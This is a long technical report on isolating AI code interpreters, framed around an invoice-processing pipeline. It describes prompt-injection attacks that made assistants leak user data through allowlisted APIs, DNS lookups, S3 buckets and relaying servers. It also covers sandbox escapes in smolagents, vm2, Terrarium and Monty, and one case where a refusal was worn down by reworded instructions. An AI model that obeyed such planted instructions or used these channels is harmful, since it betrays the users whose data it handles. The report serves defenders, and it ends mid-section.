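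The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, recommends against using any agent that both takes in untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. That would rule out the invoice pipeline. A company that wants to keep the pipeline can instead assume the model will sometimes be fooled and design the system to limit the damage.

A low success rate is less reassuring once an attacker can send many files. Suppose that a hostile invoice succeeds 0.5% of the time, so it fails with a probability of 0.995. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that 200 invoices all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The probability that at least one succeeds is

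1 - 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

To bring that down to about 10%, the company would need a success rate of 0.05% per invoice, a tenth of the original.

Real attempts are often not independent. In the Opus 4.6 test with a graphical interface and no safeguards, if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 79% of cases by the eighth attempt. It actually took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt, so many of the later attempts failed against the same difficult targets.

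The same effect could help the invoice company. If one wording in 200 always works and the other 199 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends 200 copies has only a 0.5% chance of success. If the attacker instead picks a wording at random for each invoice, the chance rises to 63%. The company might also notice an early attempt and block the sender before the remaining invoices reach the model.

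However, an attacker can practise on the same commercial model and send the company only a wording that worked. The first hostile invoice to arrive would then have a much better than 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the company would have seen none of the failed attempts. The attacker could also send the same file to other companies that use the model for similar work, and many of them might be vulnerable.

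## What damage can the code do without leaving the sandbox?

Suppose a hostile invoice gets past the filters, and the supplier's code runs in a sandbox that also holds every other supplier's prices and bank details. The code can steal these details without escaping the sandbox if it has a way to send the data out.

### What the sandbox already contains

A hijacked model in a chat assistant can also bring data into the sandbox. If the assistant can search the user's earlier conversations, mailbox or shared drive, the model can save what it finds to a file that the code can read.

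Cloud services often give the sandbox credentials. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a service for building and running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, whose code interpreter can run with a role, a set of permissions to use the customer's other AWS services. An interpreter that adds up invoices needs almost no access to those services, but according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026), the default role in AgentCore's starter kit could read everything in the customer's S3 file storage and had full access to the customer's stored passwords and keys.

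Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that any code in the interpreter could obtain the role's credentials from a service inside its virtual machine. AWS has since tightened that service for new agents. The change mainly protects against outsiders who trick agents into fetching credentials, because code already running in the interpreter can still request them. Unit 42 also says that customers, trusting the word "sandbox", often give these interpreters powerful roles that they would never give to an interpreter with open internet access.

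A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, can keep code away from the host, but it can't by itself stop the code from sending data out or using any credentials it finds (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Preventing this requires egress control, meaning rules on what network traffic may leave the sandbox. The safest rule is to block everything, but interpreters often need to download software packages or read files from a storage service, so vendors usually permit a short allowlist of destinations.

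### The attacker's account at a trusted service

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code interpreter network access. By default the code could connect only to a short list of approved sites, mainly package managers, which programmers use to download software. The list also included Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access its models. In October the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that an attacker could also have an account with that API.

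*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the resulting attack. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. The instructions make Claude retrieve the user's most recent conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox and run code that uploads the file to Anthropic. An API key, a secret string that identifies a customer, determines which account receives the upload. The document supplies the attacker's key, so the conversation goes to the attacker's account. Each upload could contain up to 30 MB, and the code could make several.

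As configured, the egress control checked that the domain was on the allowlist but not whose account would receive the file. Allowlisting a service that anyone can join therefore also allows uploads to an attacker's account. Lasso Security found a similar gap in an early test version of NemoClaw, a system for running an AI agent in a sandbox. The default settings let two programs connect to the code-hosting site GitHub, and the company used that permission to send data out. The rules restricted where data could go but provided no way to distinguish a legitimate upload from theft.

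The other barrier was Claude's judgement, which stopped the attack some of the time. The first attempt succeeded, but Claude then refused to follow the instructions for a while, apparently because a readable key in the document looked suspicious. Rehberger changed the instructions until the attack worked again.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling the problem a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. On 30 October it said that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a process error. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic could enforce this for its own API, because it runs both the sandbox and the service. Enforcing the same rule for GitHub would be harder, because the sandbox's operator would have to inspect encrypted requests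 to see which account they used.

Three months later, the same route worked in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read folders on a user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most network traffic but permits connections to Anthropic's API. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack in January 2026, two days after the product's release. A user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file that is supposed to explain how to analyse them. The file also contains instructions in tiny white type, which make Cowork upload the largest available document to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, that document was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

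Cowork never asked for approval, and the user had to expand a section of the display to see the full upload request. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, a malicious integration guide made the stronger Opus 4.5 leak customer records. These demonstrations show that the attack worked, but they don't measure how often a hidden instruction would succeed.

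According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger found but had not fixed it. Anthropic described Cowork as a research preview with unique risks and advised users not to give it access to sensitive local files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with the programmer Simon Willison that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to be this vigilant.

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. That would reduce what an attacker could steal, but it wouldn't by itself stop data from being sent to the attacker's account. PromptArmor's attack did not escape the virtual machine. A later section covers escapes.

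### Data hidden in address lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it normally has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. The domain name system (DNS) passes this query from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data from code in the sandbox without the code connecting to a website. If the code puts a stolen password in front of the attacker's domain name and looks up the result, the password reaches the attacker's server as part of the query. The server's reply can contain instructions for the code.

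AWS described the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but code running in it could still look up any public domain name. BeyondTrust exploited this with a CSV file that contained instructions. A chatbot included the file in the model's input, and the model wrote a program that followed the instructions. The program used DNS lookups to contact BeyondTrust's server, fetch commands and return the results. Using the interpreter's AWS role, BeyondTrust could then read customer details, API keys and revenue figures that it had placed in S3 for the test.

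The code never left the interpreter's Firecracker microVM, which BeyondTrust praised as strong isolation. The egress control failed because it blocked ordinary connections but not DNS lookups. Unit 42 independently found the same DNS channel and traced it to the interpreter's need to reach S3 by name, which AWS also gave as its reason for leaving DNS on. But the interpreter needed to look up only S3's names.

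BeyondTrust supplied both the malicious file and the storage that held the stolen data, so the demonstration is better evidence that the channel works than of how often a model would follow instructions in such a file. A thief also wouldn't need the demonstration's interactive commands. An invoice could contain instructions for the model to write a program that sends a few known files and then stops.

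BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. AWS said publicly that the service was "operating as expected". It recommended VPC mode for customers who needed complete isolation. In that mode, customers connect the interpreter to a private network and control its DNS themselves. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the DNS channel on 15 April.

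Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that Sandbox mode now refuses to look up names outside S3, but shows that code in this mode can still read and write other AWS customers' S3 storage, even if the interpreter has no role. An attacker can rent S3 storage and use it to receive stolen files and send commands. As with Anthropic's API, the code connects to a legitimate service but may be using an attacker's account.

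Sonrai Security doesn't consider this a flaw, because AWS documents S3 access as a feature of Sandbox mode. AWS can't know which storage each customer needs, and a stricter rule could break existing systems. In VPC mode, customers can limit access to particular storage locations themselves. BeyondTrust's statement that DNS exfiltration "is no longer possible" is correct, but data can still leave Sandbox mode through S3.

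### Why small thefts are hard to notice

DNS is a slow way to steal data. A domain name has a maximum of 253 characters, and the attacker needs some of them for the domain itself and for numbering the pieces. Suppose that 200 characters remain and that the code uses a common encoding in which four characters represent three bytes. Each lookup then carries 150 bytes. A 5 KB set of credentials needs

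5,000 / 150 ≈ 34 lookups,

while a 10 MB file needs

10,000,000 / 150 ≈ 67,000 lookups.

BeyondTrust's tool put at most 60 encoded characters in each lookup, which is 45 bytes. The table compares the two rates.

| Stolen data | Size | Lookups at 150 bytes each | Lookups at 45 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file of API keys in BeyondTrust's test | 220 bytes | 2 | 5 |
| A set of credentials | 5 KB | 34 | 112 |
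| Account numbers of 200 suppliers, at 34 characters each | 6.8 KB | 46 | 152 |
| A large document | 10 MB | about 67,000 | about 222,000 |

An alarm that counts lookups would catch only the large theft early enough to prevent most of it. If the invoice company set the limit at 500 per session, the alarm would go off after 75 KB of the large document had left, which is less than 1% of it, but it would never go off for the credentials or the account numbers. A limit of 30 would catch the theft of the credentials only after 4.5 KB of the 5 KB had left, and it might also stop legitimate sessions that download several packages.

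Checking which names the code looks up works better than counting the lookups. A pipeline that uses one storage service needs to look up only a few names, so it can refuse any other name on the first lookup. The April fix to AgentCore takes this approach. The rule has to cover the whole name, because the stolen data goes in front of the domain. Allowing every name that ends in a given domain is safe only if no attacker can receive lookups under that domain.

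Counting requests is even less useful for channels that can carry more data per request. In Rehberger's attack on Claude, a single upload could have carried the whole 10 MB document. A limit on the volume of outgoing data would catch that, but not a few hundred bytes of keys in an ordinary-looking request.

Stealing credentials may do the most damage, even though it takes the least data out of the sandbox. If the credentials work outside the sandbox, the attacker can use them to download much more data directly from the company's storage, and the sandbox's egress control can't stop those downloads. Credentials for AWS roles are temporary, which limits how long the attacker can use them. A pipeline can avoid the problem by keeping credentials outside the sandbox, as a later section explains.

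### When an approved server passes data on

An approved destination may forward data to someone else, even if the attacker has no account there. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The security startup AIR announced the flaw in October 2026.

AIR's attack used a digital certificate, a file that a computer presents to prove its identity. Code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to an approved server, which caused that server to send a request containing the stolen information to a server controlled by the attacker. Vercel's network filter didn't block this because its allowlist restricted only the sandbox's own connections, and the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly.

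Vercel had no patch as of 13 October. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out. Hoffman described the danger as an agent "going rogue", but code that a model writes because of a hostile invoice could use the same route, since the filter treats the traffic the same way whatever caused it.

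Vercel had already considered egress control, having published Tuttle's argument that a sandbox needs a network boundary two months earlier. A company that buys a sandbox with an allowlist should therefore also ask what each permitted server can be made to do, which is easier to answer when the list is short. For the invoice pipeline, the list could probably be empty, because the pipeline can copy the invoices in before the code starts and collect the report afterwards, and the company could install any packages in advance.

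### Leaks that need no code

Restricting outbound traffic from the sandbox doesn't restrict the rest of an assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak, an attack that the security group Aim Labs published in June 2025. Copilot answers questions by searching a company's emails and documents and adding relevant passages to the model's input. An outsider could email an employee text that would later enter that input alongside confidential material. The model would leak the material without any action by the employee. The attack worked because the model read the outsider's text and the company's data together. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published the attack.

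In June 2026, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, another attack that takes data from Copilot. It combined a prompt injection with two conventional bugs, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. One of the bugs made Microsoft's Bing send a request for the attacker, so a trusted server passed the data on, as in the Vercel case. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft domain but didn't have to type anything.

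On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more attacks on Copilot, found by the security company Cato Networks. The attacker sends an email, which the recipient doesn't need to open. When the recipient later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) says that data could leave through an image's address, a link to a saved file, or code.

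The image and file-link routes did not depend on a code interpreter. Like a DNS name, an image address can carry stolen text, which the attacker's server receives when the application tries to load the picture. The code route did use a sandbox, and Microsoft's documented block on outgoing traffic failed to stop it. Bernard had found outgoing traffic switched off in Copilot's sandbox in 2025, but a company can't assume such a result still applies after more than a year of changes to the product.

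Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knows of no affected customers. The researchers, whose team also found EchoLeak, complained that "too little progress has been made" since that discovery. Their record partly supports the complaint. Microsoft repaired each reported route, but the model's input still combined outsiders' text with confidential data, so researchers could look for another way to get the data out.

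An agent that can send messages has an even simpler way to leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works with the user's own permissions and can read files and other data across the company's Microsoft account. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how hidden instructions could make it leak financial and personal information. The approval step failed because Copilot Cowork automatically approved certain emails and Teams messages instead of asking the user. PromptArmor reports a high success rate, including against Claude Opus 4.7, a model from earlier in 2026.

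These messages travel through Microsoft's own systems, so blocking the sandbox's network traffic wouldn't stop them. The invoice company would have the same problem if it let the model choose who receives the finished report. It can avoid this by having the pipeline send every report to a fixed address in the finance department.

### Wrong figures and stalled runs

Some attackers don't need to take anything out of the sandbox. In the invoice pipeline, a background program like the one Park described in ChatGPT's sandbox could wait for a competitor's invoice and raise the prices on it before the model read it. Egress control would not prevent this.

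The altered total would also be hard to detect. If the model checked its arithmetic, the sum would match the invoices in the sandbox, because the program had changed those too. An employee would have to compare the figures with the original files, so the company should keep those where the code can't write to them. The attack works because nothing in a shared session separates one file's code from another file's data. A fresh sandbox for each supplier would separate them, but the company would still need a safe way to combine the results.

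Code in the sandbox can cause damage beyond its session through connected services. It can do whatever the interpreter's role permits, so BeyondTrust lists deleted infrastructure and service outages among the possible results of the AgentCore attack. If the role could only read the current month's invoices, the code could steal them but could not delete anything.

Code can also use up the processor time, memory or disk space available to the sandbox. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested seven commercial models from OpenAI and Google with 1,260 prompts. Some asked openly for harmful code, and others presented it as part of a plausible task. The benchmark, CIRCLE, also ran the resulting programs to see whether they worked, whether the model had made them safer, or whether they timed out. The models rarely refused. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests, and GPT-4.1 refused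 0.5%. Models were less cautious when the request seemed harmless.

These models are now old, and the prompts came from a user instead of a file, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to instructions in an invoice. Refusal is also an unreliable defence against this kind of harm, because a program that loads an enormous spreadsheet may exhaust the memory by accident, and the model can't always predict this from the request. Limits on time, memory and disk space work whether the overuse is accidental or deliberate. They protect the host and other customers' sandboxes, but the run still fails, which may be enough for someone who wants to delay a payment or a report.

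A file may be able to stop the system without making the model write a demanding program. While investigating Claude Cowork, PromptArmor gave Claude a short text file mislabelled as a PDF. After Claude tried to read it once, every later message in the conversation produced an error. PromptArmor thinks an attacker could cause this deliberately by hiding instructions that tell the model to create and open such a file, but it didn't demonstrate that attack. A pipeline that retried the whole batch after each error could fail all night because of one invoice. If it instead set the faulty file aside and continued in a new session, the finance department would still get its report, with one supplier missing.

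## Why do sandboxes built inside a programming language fail?

None of the thefts in the previous section required a sandbox escape, but code has repeatedly escaped from sandboxes that consist of rules inside a programming language. In the simplest version, the application runs the model's Python in the same process as its own code and data, and forbids dangerous functions, imports or attributes (the properties and functions attached to an object). The filter in PandasAI worked this way. Other products embed a separate, stricter interpreter in the application.

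In both designs, code that bypasses the rules has the same access as the application. In the invoice pipeline, that access could include the password for the accounts database.

### Speed and convenience

Developers like this approach because it is fast. One example is Monty, a small Python interpreter that Pydantic built to run code written by models. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, a sandbox takes 1.2 milliseconds to start and run ten commands. The same task takes 900 milliseconds in a Docker container (a group of processes that the operating system isolates) and 1,900 milliseconds in an online sandbox service. The comparison favours Monty somewhat, because its sandboxes came from a pool that the application had already created, while the others started from scratch.

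Developers can also install Monty like any other package, without a cloud account or container software to maintain. Pydantic says corporate security teams often have strong views about depending on an outside service.

The invoice pipeline hardly needs the speed, because starting a new online sandbox for each of 200 suppliers, one after another, would add about six minutes to an overnight run.

### Why removing a name is not enough

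In Python, a name is a label for an object, such as a function. Removing the name doesn't remove the function, which other parts of the application may still need. Objects also link to one another. A number links to its type, a type links to more general types, and a package links to the packages it uses. Code that follows these links may reach a function whose name the developer removed. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* gives the example of Python's random-number package, which links to the functions that control the operating system.

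An attacker can therefore get around a blocklist, a list of forbidden items, by finding a single path to a dangerous function that the developer missed. A new version of the language or of a library can add more paths.

JavaScript has the same problem. The maintainers of vm2, a sandbox for programs that run in Node.js (software for running JavaScript outside a browser), say that the number of ways to get from one object to another makes an airtight sandbox "extremely difficult". Patrik Simek once discontinued the project because of an escape so complicated that "fixing it seems impossible", as Simek wrote at the time. Work later resumed, and several more escapes came to light in 2026:

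- vm2 checked the functions that code passed to one version of a JavaScript feature for delayed results, but missed a closely related version. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) lists the fix in version 3.10.2.
- Code could escape through a type of error object in JavaScript. Version 3.11.0 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026).
- The blocklist left out the module that starts other programs, although it included similar modules. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* says that this affected only certain configurations and versions before 3.12.1.

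The missing module was a simple oversight. The other two flaws are harder to avoid, because a developer could list every dangerous module and still miss a path that leads to one.

### The smolagents interpreter

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, makes smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python. By default, the library ran this code on the developer's own machine, in an interpreter that Hugging Face had written with security in mind. The interpreter ran each program one operation at a time. It refused imports that the developer had not approved and operations that Hugging Face had not defined, and it stopped endless loops. It also checked the result of every operation for dangerous functions and modules.

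These checks did much more than block a list of forbidden words, but they still missed some paths. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reported one of them, CVE-2025-9959, with a severity of 7.6 out of 10. Python stores many of the links between objects and types in attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores. The interpreter's checks on these attributes were incomplete, so code could follow the links from a harmless function to one that starts programs, then run commands on the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) lists the fix in version 1.21.0.

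The attack required prompt injection because the interpreter ran only code the model wrote. Hugging Face listed prompt injection among the risks in its guide, but also said that targeted attacks on the interpreter would require a compromised model. This understated the risk, because an uncompromised model can also write hostile code if it follows instructions in a file. JFrog's published demonstration passed the code straight to the interpreter, so it proves that the boundary failed but doesn't show how often a model would write such code.

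Researchers had already found other escapes. GitLab's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* (2025) describes one that used modules the interpreter permitted. Version 1.17.0 fixed it. *huggingface / smolagents*, a page on the bug bounty site huntr, lists escapes that two people reported on 30 July 2025. Huntr marked both as duplicates of earlier reports, so several people had evidently found the same flaws independently.

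In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reported that the fix for CVE-2025-9959 was also incomplete and that code could still get past the interpreter in a development build of version 1.25.0. The record lists no fixed version and says that Hugging Face did not respond to the report.

Hugging Face's advice on this interpreter was inconsistent for some time. Its security guide said that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure, and that the only secure option was to run the code away from the developer's own environment, for example in a Docker container or a remote service. But its reference page for version 1.25.0, *Python code executors*, still called the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code". Hugging Face changed the page for version 1.26.0 to say that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox".

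JFrog likewise advised developers against using the local interpreter and suggested the library's WebAssembly option as one alternative. The reference page for version 1.26.0 no longer lists that option.

### What WebAssembly guarantees

WebAssembly is a low-level code format designed for web browsers that also runs elsewhere. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't read or write outside it. It can open a file or connect to a network only by calling functions that the surrounding software gives it.

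To run Python this way, a developer compiles a Python interpreter to WebAssembly. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, did this with a small interpreter and added some C code written by an AI model. Willison is not a C programmer, but considers the risk acceptable because a serious mistake in that code should at worst make the run fail. The memory isolation supports this view, provided that the software running the WebAssembly has no flaw. Willison also asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded by June 2026. This is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because newer models are more capable and a specialist might succeed where GPT-5.5 failed.

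The guarantee covers only the WebAssembly program, so its practical value depends on the functions the program receives. Suppose the invoice company gives the code a function that reads a file. If the function accepts any file name, the code can read the application's passwords without breaking WebAssembly. A correctly written function that accepts only an invoice number would limit the code to reading invoices.

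### How code got out of Terrarium

Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, is an example of how this design can fail. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a tool for running untrusted code from users or language models. It ran Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, in Node.js inside a Docker container.

The CERT Coordination Center's advisory, *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), traces the escape to a single object. In a browser, Python code running in Pyodide can use a JavaScript object that represents the web page. Node.js has no web page, so Terrarium's developers substituted an ordinary JavaScript object, which automatically came with links to the language's built-in objects. Sandboxed Python code could follow these links to the internal functions of Node.js and then run any command. Nothing in the advisory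 suggests that WebAssembly's memory isolation failed.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Its description refers to administrator rights on a "host process", meaning the Node.js process around the Python code, not the host machine. An attacker would still be inside the Docker container, but could read the application's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and connect to databases and other services on the container's network. CERT warns that an attacker might also be able to escape the container, but doesn't describe how.

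Comparing Terrarium's score of 9.3 with smolagents' 7.6 can be misleading. The Terrarium score is for an attacker who can already run code in the sandbox, while the smolagents score reflects the need for someone else to act first. To attack either product through an invoice, a supplier would have to get the model to write the hostile code.

Cohere patched this vulnerability in version 1.0.1 but has archived the project, so it will not fix any that people find later. Security scanners may wrongly flag version 1.0.1 as vulnerable, because a copy of the vulnerability record at GCVE still listed it as affected in September 2026. That copy probably predates CERT's correction of 24 April.

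Terrarium's mistake was specific, but Pyodide is a risky foundation for a sandbox on a server. A developer at Grist, which makes spreadsheet software, pointed out in notes on a similar project that Pyodide was made for the browser, and that the browser does the sandboxing. Python code that reaches JavaScript in a browser is still subject to the browser's restrictions. In Node.js, JavaScript can normally open files and start programs, so an attacker whose code reaches it may be able to do anything the application can.

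The WebAssembly option in smolagents reduced this danger by using Deno, an alternative to Node.js that withholds such access unless the developer grants it. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, also built a sandbox that combined Pyodide with Deno. But it archived the sandbox in January 2026 and advises against using it in production.

### Starting with nothing

Pydantic thinks developers who start with a full system and remove the dangerous parts are "working backwards". Pydantic's interpreter, Monty, starts with no access to files, the network or the application's settings, and the developer adds individual functions. Monty has no operation for opening a file on the host, so hostile code can't find a hidden path to one. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, Monty is still a language-level sandbox, with no container or virtual machine around it.

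This design largely avoids the blocklist problem, but the interpreter itself can have bugs. In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored outside the sandbox. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs did so in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) explains that Monty could release a list's memory while still sorting the list. An attacker could then put other data in that memory and make the interpreter run code of their choosing.

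Monty is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, but the bug involved a small section where the developers had switched off some of Rust's checks. Version 0.0.16 fixed it. Running Monty inside WebAssembly should have kept the damage within WebAssembly's own memory. Willison (2026) had run it that way two months earlier, as described in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

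Nobody escaped the sandbox in the second round of the contest, which began at the end of May with a prize of $10,000. That is encouraging, although a contest can't show that no bugs remain. *Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) quotes Prefect, a company that uses Monty in its own software and helped pay for the prize, as saying that with an embedded interpreter, an escape "is a host compromise".

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that Pydantic has since moved Monty out of the application's process and into a separate one. Monty can also run on another machine, so an attacker who escapes reaches that machine instead of the one running the application. Monty's start-up time was low when measured after this change, which suggests that developers gain little by keeping the code in the application's own process.

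Monty would also be awkward for the invoice pipeline. Pydantic said at launch that Monty would probably never support third-party packages, which Python programs normally need to read Excel files. The application would have to open each workbook itself and pass the figures to Monty, which could expose the company's own server to parser bugs.

### Accidents and extra layers

Language-level restrictions are more useful against mistakes than against attackers. A model that is trying to help may write an endless loop or delete the wrong folder, but it has no reason to look for a way around the restrictions. The developers of agex, a framework for agents, designed its restrictions to prevent such accidents. They say agex is much safer than running the code directly, but no substitute for a virtual machine when the code comes from unknown sources. Code that a model writes after reading a stranger's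 invoice should be treated as code from an unknown source.

The restrictions can also form an extra layer inside stronger isolation, so that an attacker needs a second flaw to reach the host. The vm2 maintainers recommend this, saying their sandbox should not be the only line of defence. Terrarium's container provided the outer layer, but an attacker who escaped the sandbox could already reach the passwords and network connections inside the container.

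An inner layer can also enforce rules that are hard to set at the operating system level. In Monty, the application receives each request for an outside function and can refuse it. The company could let the code read one supplier's invoices but not another's, even if both were in the same database.

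## What do containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines stop, and what do they leave exposed?

An attacker who escapes a language-level sandbox can run code as an ordinary program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, mainly determines what that program can reach, because it controls memory, files, devices and processes. To read from a disk, for example, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

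Suppose the code for the monthly report opens the workbook march.xlsx. Python makes a system call that passes the file's path. The processor switches from the program to the kernel, which finds the file, checks that the program's user account may read it, and returns a number that the program uses for later reads. Without isolation, the same steps would open a file of database passwords if the account had access to it. Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines each change a different part of this sequence.

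### How a container opens a file

A container has no kernel of its own, so the host's kernel opens march.xlsx as it would for any other program, but with extra restrictions.

The kernel first checks the type of system call against a filter, called seccomp on Linux. The filter can refuse requests that an invoice program never needs, such as loading new code into the kernel. It has to permit opening files, because almost every program opens them. It receives only the path's memory address, not the path itself, so it can't distinguish march.xlsx from the password file.

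A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of part of the system, such as the folder tree, the network connections or the list of running programs. When code in a container tries to open the host's password file, the kernel looks up the path in the container's own folder tree, which contains Python, its libraries and copies of the invoices. The host's password file is not in that tree, so no path leads to it. Another kind of namespace can make the container's administrator account an ordinary account on the host, but many containers run without it.

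Once the kernel has found the file, it reads the contents and counts the memory and disk activity against the container's control group. A control group limits how much of these resources a group of processes can use, but not which files they can open.

The kernel that enforces these restrictions also receives the hostile program's requests. The restrictions are stored in the kernel's memory, so an attacker can remove them if a bug anywhere in the kernel's file or network code lets the program change that memory. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security design for AI agents, that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. An escape also exposes the other containers on the machine, because they share the kernel.

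Flaws in the software that sets up containers can also expose the host. In Leaky Vessels, a group of flaws disclosed in 2024, the main one was in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. When runc started a container, it could leave open a reference to a folder on the host, and code in the container could use that reference to reach the host's files. The namespace hid those files from lookups that started in the container's own folder tree, but a lookup could start from the open reference instead. Version 1.1.12 of runc fixed the flaw. Prediction Guard's *AI agent sandbox best practices* lists three related flaws in BuildKit, which builds the file packages that containers start from. A company therefore has to update its container software as well as its kernel.

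The sandboxes that come with coding assistants usually share the host's kernel too. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) classifies those in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as relying on the operating system or a programming language for isolation. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but thinks tools such as Seatbelt, in which the Mac's kernel enforces a policy on a program, are harder to compare.

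### How gVisor opens a file

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, which means that it runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's special powers.

When the invoice code makes a system call to open march.xlsx, gVisor intercepts it. gVisor looks up the path in its own records of the sandbox's files, checks the permissions and creates the number the program will use for later reads. If the contents are on the host, gVisor gets them through a limited set of system calls, and a seccomp filter stops it from making others. gVisor can handle many other requests from its own records, such as listing the sandbox's running processes.

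A flaw in Linux's path lookup is much less useful to an attacker inside gVisor, because gVisor's developers wrote their lookup code separately and it probably doesn't contain the same mistake. gVisor has its own bugs, but an attacker who exploits one normally gains control of only a restricted process. To take over the host, the attacker needs a second flaw in the part of the host's kernel that this process can still reach.

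The extra step slows down system calls, so the effect on a program depends on how many it makes. Adding up four thousand invoice lines that are already in memory needs hardly any, so it runs at almost normal speed. Loading a large Python library may involve opening hundreds of small files, and each request to open one passes through gVisor. Prediction Guard (2026), which sells AI security software, says the slowdown is measurable for programs that use disks or networks heavily.

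Anthropic accepts that drawback for its chat assistant, claude.ai, which uses gVisor according to Willison (2026). gVisor suits a service that runs many short programs for different users, because each program needs little from the host and can run without first starting a virtual machine.

### How a microVM opens a file

A virtual machine is an imitation computer that runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The software that runs the virtual machine, called a hypervisor, uses processor features to confine the guest kernel to memory set aside for that machine.

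When code in a Firecracker microVM opens march.xlsx, the guest kernel handles the system call as any Linux kernel would. It finds the file on a virtual disk and requests numbered blocks from that disk. Firecracker, a program on the host, reads those blocks from a large file that holds the disk's contents and copies them into the guest's memory. Firecracker never receives the path, and the guest kernel can look up a path only on the disks it has been given, however the hostile code writes it.

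An attacker would usually have to take over the guest kernel before reaching the host, because an ordinary program inside the virtual machine can't send malformed requests straight to the virtual disk. The attacker would then need a flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker offers few devices, which leaves less code to attack. A companion program called the jailer can also restrict the Firecracker process, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't immediately get access to the rest of the host.

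Designers can even leave out the network card. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that does this and gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM. The host communicates with the microVM through three channels, for commands, outgoing connections and start-up settings. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end tests, including one in which it refused a connection to a cloud provider's internal address. But it does not yet use the jailer, so an attacker who broke out of Firecracker would meet one fewer barrier.

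Kata Containers lets companies keep their existing container software but run the containers inside virtual machines. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, runs them in groups called pods, and Kata starts a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel for each pod. Developers can still package their programs as containers. Kata can use several hypervisors, including Firecracker.

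In many Kata installations, the container's files reach the guest through a folder shared by the host. When code in the guest opens march.xlsx, the virtual machine sends the request by file name to a program on the host, which opens the file. That program must make sure the name doesn't lead outside the shared folder. Firecracker's virtual disk avoids this problem because the host handles only disk blocks, not file names.

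### What the stronger isolation costs

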